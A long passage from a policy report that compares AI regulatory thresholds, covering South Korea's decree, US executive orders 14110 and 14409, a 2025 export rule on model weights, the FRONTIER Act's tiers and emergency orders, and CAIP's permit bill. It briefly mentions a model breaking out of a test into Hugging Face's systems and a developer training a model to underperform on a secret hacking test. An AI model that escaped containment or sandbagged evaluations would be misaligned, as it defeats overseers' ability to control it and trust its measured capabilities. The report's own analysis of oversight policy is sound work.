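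The example is plausible because the ministry that drafts the decree is also responsible for building up the country's AI industry. Its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote in September 2026 that South Korea "cannot afford" to slow AI down. He argued that a country trying to catch up is in a different position from the leaders, though he also called for brakes that work. The ministry is backing the development of South Korean foundation models and wants a national frontier model, so it may have to decide whether the safety duties apply to a project it has funded.

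If Chambers' summary is right, the Assembly defined the covered systems by compute alone, and the government's decree both set the figure and added two conditions that narrow the class. Both conditions can be defended, since compute is a poor measure of danger, but they affect who is covered at least as much as the figure does, and the Assembly never voted on them. The Assembly could write them into the Act, along with a duty to publish which models meet them, and keep most of the speed of a decree by letting the government adjust the compute figure.

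## US executive orders, from a compute line to a classified test

In October 2023, Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set the US federal government's first compute threshold for AI by requiring companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Donald Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which instead uses a classified test of how good a model is at hacking.

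Submitting a model under the 2026 scheme is voluntary, and the order sets no penalty for declining. This report covers the scheme alongside the binding laws because its trigger is a capability that the government itself measures, while the laws in force rely mainly on compute.

### Executive Order 14110

An executive order can impose duties on companies only if a statute gives the president that power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

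The White House order defined a "dual-use foundation model" largely by what it could do. The model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. Safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition, and the European Commission later took the same view of its own systemic-risk class.

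This was a capability threshold on paper, but there was no agreed way to test for it. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the order therefore applied the reporting duties to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with fast links between its machines (over 100 gigabits per second) and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second for training AI

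The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because a model that specialises in genetic data could be dangerous at a much smaller size. Suppose a company trained a model with 20 billion parameters on one trillion tokens of DNA:

6 × (2 × 10^10) × (1 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

It would have had to report that model, whereas a general chatbot could use about 800 times as much compute without reaching its threshold. These separate thresholds partly addressed Newsom's later complaint about SB 1047 that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous. None of the three state laws copied them.

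The cluster threshold was set in operations per second rather than total operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can theoretically perform up to about 10^15 operations per second at the numerical precision most common in training, so a cluster of about 100,000 would have qualified. But the order didn't specify a precision, and the same chip is about twice as fast with less precise arithmetic, so an owner could have disputed whether the threshold was closer to 50,000 chips or 100,000.

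Cluster owners had to report the location and computing power of their clusters. These reports could have helped the government check on developers, because a company with a very large cluster and no reported models would have stood out.

Developers had to provide information on an ongoing basis about:

- current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were secured
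- the results of red-teaming, and what the company had done to make the model safer

The duties also applied to companies that intended to develop such a model, so a report could be due before training began. Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, a company had to report only the results of relevant tests it had conducted, on topics such as biological weapons and self-replication. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection applies here, since a company that ran no tests had no bad results to report. The reporting section did not stop a company from training or releasing a model.

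A separate part of the order required the Commerce Department to propose rules that would have made cloud companies report foreign customers who used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The default threshold was again 10^26 operations, but it applied only to training on a cluster that met the cluster threshold.

The Commerce Department was supposed to update the technical conditions regularly, which would have been much easier than amending a statute. But a later president can remove a trigger set by executive order just as easily. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that Trump's Executive Order 14148 rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The 10^26 figure remains in the state laws and South Korea's decree.

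### An export threshold that moved with open models

A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, put a second 10^26 threshold into an export rule. The rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights. BIS reasoned that the weights are the part of a model most worth stealing, because the architecture and code are often published or fairly easy to reconstruct.

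The rule required a licence to send any country the weights of the most advanced "closed-weight" models, which their developers keep private. It exempted "open-weight" models, which anyone can download. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, BIS considered training compute a reasonable proxy for performance.

The unusual feature was that the threshold could rise without anyone revising it. The National Law Review explains that the rule didn't cover a model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced model whose weights had been published. In effect:

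threshold = the larger of 10^26 and C

Here C is the training compute of the most advanced open-weight model. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, was too small to raise the threshold. But if a company had released the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would have risen to that level, and a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would no longer have needed a licence.

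This design makes sense for an export control, because guarding a model achieves little if a foreign government can download a better one. It also avoids the EU's problem of a fixed threshold going out of date.

But the rule compared compute, so a very efficient open-weight model would not have raised the threshold even if it outperformed closed models that used far more compute. Companies also needed to know how much compute a rival had used to train its model, which many developers don't disclose. They could classify their own models using BIS guidance and technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS for a ruling.

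A large exception limited the rule's effect on the best-known developers. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could export closed weights without applying for a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. The rule also reached some models trained abroad on chips made with US technology.

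Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule, and the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told officials not to enforce it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The licence requirement for weights therefore never took practical effect, and it is unknown whether the moving threshold would have worked.

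### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The trigger in Trump's order doesn't depend on compute. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

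The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes the determination after consulting other officials. The wording most naturally refers only to the threshold, but Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* interprets it as including the final decision on each model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

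The order also directed the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which the developer can help choose. The public release could come later still. The partners are supposed to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have a similar model.

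Section 3(c) rules out using the section to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit system for new models.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Export rule on weights (2025) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Training compute, or a cluster's peak speed | Training compute | Cyber capability |
| Line | 10^26 operations, 10^23 for biological data, or 10^20 per second for clusters | 10^26 operations, or more if a leading open-weight model used more | Classified |
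| Determination | The company | The company, or BIS if asked | The NSA director |
| Consequence | Mandatory reports | Export licence, with exceptions | Voluntary access for the government |
| Revision | Commerce Department | Rose automatically with open-weight models | The agencies, in secret |
| Status | Revoked January 2025 | Withdrawn May 2025 | In force |

Trump's order uses a more relevant measure than the crude compute threshold in Biden's, but it imposes no duty, as Biden's did. Its test is also narrow. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it, even though such a model was one of the main examples in Biden's definition.

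### How voluntary it is in practice

Developers can decline to cooperate, but they can't stop the NSA from assessing any model it can obtain. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that the agency may not even tell a developer the result, because the order requires it to share assessments only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that being labelled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all". The label carries no duties under the order, but customers or other parts of the government might still treat a labelled model differently. A developer that disputes the label can't rely on the order in court, because it creates no enforceable rights.

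The government also has binding powers outside the order, and used them ten days after Trump signed it. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a notice that a company needs a licence for specified exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter covered the company's Mythos and Fable models and any access to them by foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employs. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

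RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* attributes the letter partly to a disagreement over a possible way around the models' safeguards. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the department lifted the requirement on 30 June, after 18 days. Kessler later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

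The letter had no published trigger, and it can't have resulted from the classified threshold, which the agencies had until August to set. But it affects how developers will see the voluntary scheme. Section 3(c) limits only what the government can do under section 3, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under existing law. A company that refuses to share a powerful model knows that the Commerce Department could send it a similar letter. This is why critics such as Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, call the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The description is fair for a company in Anthropic's position in June, though there is little public evidence that the government has similarly threatened others.

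### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Axios that the administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Three days later, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House decided not to publish the framework, so outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended or heard about the meetings.

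According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's employees have limited access to it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

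The limit on employees' access may be the most significant of these terms because it would restrict internal deployment, which the EU's AI Act may not cover and the US state laws address only through frameworks and reports. But the limit would last at most 30 days, near the end of development, when employees may already have been using the model for months.

Leaving out open-weight models is hard to defend. The 2025 export rule exempted them because controlling the export of something already public is pointless. That reasoning doesn't apply to a review before release, which is arguably most useful for open-weight models because a developer can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, adds that Chinese open-weight models are among those that worry Washington most. A voluntary US scheme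 would probably have had little effect on the Chinese models, but it could have covered American ones.

Very little is public about how the government has used the framework. It had already reviewed some models informally. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Semafor expected the framework to resemble these reviews, in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. In late August, an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" models, but its deputy director didn't disclose which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

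By mid-October, the framework was still unpublished and the White House had also announced a voluntary accord with the industry, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have publicly named any model as a covered frontier model.

### Should the test be secret?

There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid the label, without making the model much less dangerous. A serious test of hacking ability might also include unfixed software flaws or techniques that the NSA uses itself, and publishing those would help attackers.

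But a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't plan for it. It can ask whether its model qualifies, but only by approaching the government about an unreleased product. Companies that officials haven't briefed are worse off, because they have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. Nolan reports that smaller developers also worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" models from the large companies.

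The secrecy also prevents anyone outside the government from checking its decisions. Researchers would have no way to show that the test was at fault if the NSA set the threshold too high and missed a dangerous model, and rivals would probably never know if officials raised it to spare a favoured company. The Cato Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for it, both criticised the secrecy. Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that by early September federal agencies also faced a lawsuit over the framework, amid allegations that the administration could be using it to hide corruption.

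The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems as part of its work, so a model that is unusually good at hacking is useful to it as well as dangerous. That is a reason for someone else to review its decisions, though it doesn't mean the NSA would misjudge a model. Few other agencies have the expertise to test one. The most obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit. But officials told the center to pause public reports on its own model reviews while the administration carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

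Hiding the test tasks provides most of the benefits of secrecy, and the government could do that while publishing much of the rest. Exam boards publish a syllabus and keep the questions secret. The NSA could describe in words what a covered model can do, for example that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software without human help. It could also publish how many models it has assessed and labelled. The order classifies the benchmarking process, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) makes clear that it simply doesn't require the administration to publish the voluntary framework. The administration made a separate decision to keep the definitions, the review procedure and the choice of trusted partners private, and protecting the test doesn't justify that decision.

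The lack of notice matters less while a developer can refuse to take part. If Congress made reviews mandatory, as some federal bills would, a company could face penalties for crossing a threshold it had no way of knowing. A court might well find that unfair, even if it accepted that the individual test questions had to stay secret.

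## The FRONTIER Act and its cumulative tiers

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require outside review of the largest AI developers, using publicly stated thresholds. Six members of the US House of Representatives, three from each party, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). It has not become law.

The bill would sort developers into three tiers by training compute, revenue and spending on AI, and each tier would add duties to those of the tiers below it. Separately, a finding that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a company from releasing the model, using it internally or continuing to develop it. None of the three state laws gives any official that power.

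### The three tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same compute threshold as the state laws. It defines a frontier developer as any entity that has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. To reach either of the two higher tiers, a company must also meet both a revenue and a spending condition. These conditions cover the previous 36 months, include the company's affiliates, and are checked again on the first day of every month.

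| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register and pay a fee; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
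| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a government-licensed verifier to assess the company's risk controls continuously |

AI spending includes money for development, training, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company treats it in its accounts. The definition doesn't mention the cost of running a finished model for customers. A company that uses the same data centres for training and for serving customers would therefore have to divide the cost between the two, and a company near a threshold would have some choice in how to divide it.

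Suppose a start-up called Alder has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Over three years, it has earned $20 million and spent $3 billion of its investors' money on AI. Its spending is three times the threshold for a large developer, but its revenue is too low, so it stays in the bottom tier and needs no framework or audit. If it earns another $35 million the next month, its revenue will reach about $55 million, and it will become a large developer on the first of the following month. After the law's first year, it would have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor.

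Birch, an invented software company, has also trained a frontier model. Its revenue in the past three years was $1.5 billion, $2 billion and $3 billion, for a total of $6.5 billion. Its AI spending was $1 billion, $3 billion and $7 billion, for a total of $11 billion. It is therefore a very large developer and has all the duties in the table. If its AI spending had totaled $9.5 billion, it would not need a verifier.

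California's law puts a company in its upper tier only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so Alder would have to grow enormously before it had to publish a framework there. The federal revenue condition is much easier to meet and excludes only laboratories that sell almost nothing. But the federal spending condition could exclude companies that the states cover. For example, a firm that trained a frontier model, had $600 million in annual revenue and spent $500 million on AI over three years would count as large under California's law but not under the FRONTIER Act.

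The bill's definition of an affiliate may contain a drafting mistake, which Congress could fix with a few words. It describes companies that control one another "through an intermediary", whereas such definitions usually cover direct control as well. Read literally, it might leave out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, which would make it easier to divide spending between the two.

### What changes for developers in the lower tiers

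Many of the duties follow the state laws closely, but the bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly. California concluded that OpenAI did not have to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face, partly because loss of control counts there only if it causes death or injury. Under the FRONTIER Act, any loss of control over a frontier model would count, as would any unauthorised access to its weights. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a company could still dispute whether a particular case qualifies, but that would be hard to do if a model had broken out of a test and into another company's systems.

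A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run most of the scheme. If lives were in imminent danger, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

Penalties would also apply to every frontier developer, while California's apply only to large ones. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A large developer that went a year without a framework could owe $365 million. Failing to register would cost $10,000 a day, ten times the figure in New York and Illinois.

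As in California, a large developer would write its own risk thresholds into its framework and then have to follow them. But the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, including how they deal with these thresholds. The Under Secretary could use that power to rule out thresholds so high that no model would reach them, or could just require each developer to have some. A developer could still change its framework and publish its reasons up to 30 days later.

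### Licensed verifiers

The yearly audit of a large developer would check whether the company had followed its own framework. For a very large developer, an independent verification organisation (IVO) would also judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough, which auditors in Illinois don't have to do.

An IVO is a private organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. An applicant must submit a plan describing its tests and methods, and how it will keep them up to date as models change. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. The Under Secretary can also set up expert panels to advise on licences.

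The verifier would see far more than the EU's scientific panel does. The developer must give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including those involved in internal use of models. The verifier then follows a fixed cycle:

1. At least every six months, it sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company can't hold it back.
2. Within 14 days, the developer describes what it has done or will do about any recommended corrections.
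3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its response with the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If a model turns out to have new capabilities that undermine an earlier conclusion, the verifier has seven days to send a supplementary report. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

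The verifier must apply an unusual standard. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The bill doesn't prescribe a formula, but the obvious way to apply this is to compare expected values. Suppose a verifier expects $200 billion in benefits from a model, and sees a 1% chance that it will cause a disaster costing $5 trillion:

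0.01 × $5 trillion = $50 billion

The benefits are four times as large, so the model passes, despite a one-in-a-hundred chance of an enormous disaster. The US aviation standard limits how often a catastrophic failure may occur, no matter how profitable the aircraft is. Estimates of AI risk are also unreliable, so two competent verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Adding a fixed limit on catastrophic risk to the comparison with benefits would at least prevent a model's usefulness from justifying almost any danger.

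Verifiers also can't order a developer to do anything. The bill penalises a very large developer that fails to respond to a report, but sets no specific penalty for one that responds and then ignores the advice. The Under Secretary's rules are supposed to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill this gap.

The developer chooses and pays its verifier, so an IVO known to be strict could lose business. The bill bans payments that depend on the result of a yearly audit but leaves verifiers' conflicts of interest to regulations. But an IVO has a strong reason to write down its doubts, because it must lose its licence if a model it verified fails the standard, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

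People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations would become verifiers, because a disaster could cost many times their assets. But this protection is so broad that the threat of losing their licence is almost the only incentive verifiers have to be careful.

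The verifier duty might also never begin. It starts one year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with the capacity to take on a client. The Act sets a deadline for writing the licensing rules but not for granting that licence, so a government that disliked the scheme could write the rules and then reject every applicant as not good enough.

### The emergency trigger

The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, with the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion, but it adds cyber weapons and covers any weapons assistance that is not publicly available. A risk is "imminent" if it is "present or impending".

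That wording is broader than it sounds, because it requires only the risk to be present, not the disaster itself. A model that could give a novice secret help with a biological weapon arguably presents such a risk every day it is available. A court would probably read "imminent" more strictly, but the bill gives the Secretary plenty of room to argue for the broader reading.

A verifier must refer a case to the Secretary within 72 hours of making a qualifying finding. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes this as a duty to refer any model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill is narrower, because the verifier must also find that the model's safeguards are unacceptable. A model could therefore pose an imminent risk and not require referral if the verifier thought its benefits outweighed that risk.

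The Secretary can decline to act on a referral and can also act without one. An emergency order can apply to any frontier developer, including a small one like Alder that has no verifier.

The process starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis, including a technical assessment if the Secretary has published methods for making one. Counting from the day the developer receives a provisional order, the latest dates are:

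| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide on a request made on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses if no final order has replaced it |
| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer can shorten the provisional order by asking for a hearing immediately, because the order also lapses seven days after the Secretary decides on the request. The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point. If the danger passes before the order expires, the Secretary must lift it.

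An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the order specified otherwise, later models trained substantially on its outputs. A developer therefore couldn't avoid a ban by fine-tuning the model or training a successor to imitate it.

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and must let the developer see the information behind it. But the Secretary can choose the hearing officer and makes the final decision, so the burden of proof protects the developer less than it would before a judge.

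Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If a provisional order lapsed and no final order replaced it, a developer could lose 45 days of business without ever getting an ordinary court ruling on whether the order was lawful. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., would hear challenges to final orders quickly, but could overturn an order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

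Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Forty-five days is a long time in the commercial life of a frontier model, but the procedure is better than the one behind the export letter Anthropic received in June, which had no published trigger. Under the FRONTIER Act, emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The government could still claim another ground for a similar letter, such as ordinary export policy, but a developer could challenge that claim in court.

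### Thresholds that can only go up

The bill allows the Under Secretary to increase the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower them. It also requires a review every two years of whether an increase is warranted.

This fits badly with the section's stated purpose, which is for the Under Secretary to choose thresholds that cover the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. If better algorithms let a developer train a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, serving that purpose would mean lowering the compute threshold. An official might argue that the section implies a power to do so. But since *Loper Bright*, a court would interpret the text for itself, and the word "increase" is unambiguous.

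The compute threshold matters most because everything else in the bill depends on it. Neither the transparency rules nor an emergency order could apply to a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, however dangerous it was. The European Commission can lower its own compute threshold and can designate a model below it.

Congress has a decent reason to limit an agency's power to extend its own reach, and cheaper computing and inflation will tend to bring more companies over fixed thresholds anyway. But the case for a limit is much weaker for emergency orders, which already require a finding about a particular model. Congress could keep the one-way rule for routine duties and let the Secretary issue emergency orders against any model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

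### Does company size belong in the trigger?

The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers follow part of the argument for entity-based triggers in Ball and Ramakrishnan's 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper. A verifier examines how the whole company manages risk, so it can find dangers that don't lie in any single model. The paper's example threshold was $1 billion in AI spending in one year, so the bill's threshold of $1 billion over three years would cover companies that spend less each year.

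The FRONTIER Act applies its company tests only after a developer has crossed the compute threshold, so it loses much of the durability that Ball and Ramakrishnan expected from a threshold based on the company. A company that spent $15 billion on AI but kept every model just below 10^26 FLOP would have no duties under the bill. Under their approach, spending alone would bring it under the law.

In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Obernolte describes the bill as focusing on "the largest developers and most advanced models". These are not always the same, because training a frontier model can cost much less than the upper tiers assume. The H100 chip in the European Commission's worked example performs about 1.8 × 10^18 operations per hour. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

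10^26 ÷ (1.8 × 10^18) ≈ 56 million chip-hours, or about $110 million

Salaries and failed experiments would add to this, but a company could cross the compute threshold while spending far less than $1 billion. It would then be in the bottom tier, which doesn't require a framework, auditor or verifier.

The emergency power covers such a company, but the Secretary would first have to notice the danger. The company's published reports only have to describe catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, and it isn't required to have a framework. The Secretary would probably have to rely on the government's own tests or on incident reports, which the bill also lets members of the public submit. Letting the Under Secretary order a verifier's assessment of any frontier developer would help a great deal, but the bill as drafted allows this only for very large ones.

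### The earlier draft and the dispute over state laws

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. The draft also covered topics such as workforce development, AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes the July bill as a stand-alone measure drawn from the draft.

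The contents list of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American AI Act* (2026) already included transparency duties, assessments by independent verification organisations, and a section protecting whistleblowers from retaliation. The FRONTIER Act lacks whistleblower protection, which is a loss because employees are often the first to know that a company has misreported its compute or ignored its own framework.

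The drafts also differ on preemption, the rule that lets a federal law displace state laws. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the June draft would have blocked state laws on model development for three years. The FRONTIER Act blocks fewer state laws, only those on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but it blocks them with no end date. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. California's public nuisance claim against OpenAI would probably survive because public nuisance law doesn't single out AI developers.

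Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, but the bill's wording leaves some doubt about whether it would displace them. The bill forbids states to adopt or enforce requirements that impose "new substantive obligations", and a state whose law was already in force could argue that its obligations were not new.

If the bill does displace those laws, California could be unable to enforce its framework requirement for a year before a federal one takes effect. The ban on state rules has no delayed start, while developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and longer to hire verifiers. Delaying preemption until the federal duties apply would close this gap.

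Obernolte's office argues that a single national standard would prevent a patchwork of rules. The Tech Oversight Project objected to the June draft in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, arguing that federal law would become a ceiling that states could not exceed. For now, the FRONTIER Act would be stricter than any state's existing rules, since no state has verifiers or emergency orders. The objection would become much stronger if a later Under Secretary raised the thresholds or never licensed a verifier, because states could not respond with rules of their own. State attorneys general could still opt in to receive reports and sue developers under the federal law.

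### Support and prospects

The narrower preemption won over some critics of the June draft. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent auditing of AI companies, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far but still wanted changes. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the model of independent verification, also welcomed the bill. Both groups have long argued for such outside checks, so their support is unsurprising, though Fathom says it takes no money from AI companies.

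The Hugging Face break-in added some urgency. In August, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted new language on containing models and a September committee session to amend the bill and vote on it. On 16 September, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act on AI immediately, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). But by the end of the month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) described a measure on electricity costs as the only AI legislation Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections.

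LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the science committee. As of early December 2026, neither committee appears to have voted on it. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. Democrats are set to control both chambers from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), which could give Trahan more leverage in negotiating a new version, including over how much power the states keep.

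## Proposals that escalate from registration to prohibition

Even the FRONTIER Act's highest tier lets a company keep training, and only a separate emergency order can stop a model. Other proposals, none of which is law, would make prohibition the highest tier. A 2024 bill drafted by the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, would require developers to register large training runs, then to get permits, and finally to meet conditions that probably no current model could satisfy. A 2025 Senate bill would require federal testing and have officials advise Congress on what should follow. A draft treaty would ban large training runs outright.

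### CAIP's four levels of concern

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to regulate models at four levels. The blogger Zvi goes through the bill section by section in *RTFB*.

| Level | Line | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
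| Low concern | Less than 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | Nothing |
| Medium concern | At least 10^24 FLOP, without meeting the criteria for a higher level | Register the training plan and test the model every month |
| High concern | A capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Get separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment |
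| Extremely high concern | The agency defines it within 12 months | The agency sets the deployment requirements within 30 months |

A model can move from medium to high concern during training. If it scores 80% on any of the benchmarks listed in the bill, the developer has to stop training and report the result.

The model in the California example has 200 billion parameters and a planned total of 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP. That is over 100 times the 10^24 threshold, so under this proposal the company would have to register before it starts training. It would have to state who is training the model, where, for what purpose and how much compute it will use at most. It would also have to give the model's final benchmark scores, which it could only forecast at that point.

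Suppose the early versions are well behind the frontier, but in the fourth month the model scores 82% on a listed benchmark. The company must stop training until it gets a permit. A randomly chosen panel of three officials has 60 days to approve the application, attach conditions, ask for changes or refuse. The company can appeal a refusal to a board and then to the courts. If it resumes training after a refusal, the people responsible could go to prison for 10 to 25 years. Working on such a model without applying for a permit is only a misdemeanour, punishable by at most a year in prison, so a company that expected a refusal would risk less by not applying.

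The company needs another permit to release the finished model. Among other things, the panel considers evidence that the model is "robustly aligned", the company's plan for shutting it down, and the danger that it could advance AI capabilities by itself. The panel also scores the applicant's resources and reputation. A developer with good safeguards therefore can't be sure of a permit, and the panel could reject a newcomer but approve an established company with a similar model.

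When the agency writes the bill's requirements for the top level, it must consider whether there are mathematical proofs that a system is aligned, and whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction or to replicate on its own. Zvi concludes that no system dangerous enough to belong in this class could currently meet such conditions. The bill never uses the word "ban" for this level, at least in his account, and the agency could write less strict conditions, so how close this comes to a prohibition depends on rules that don't exist yet.

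### The administrator's power to change the lines

The head of the new agency could update the bill's technical definitions by regulation, and would have to review the high-concern thresholds every year and correct any that were inadequate. Zvi points out that the review should also cover whether each threshold is still necessary.

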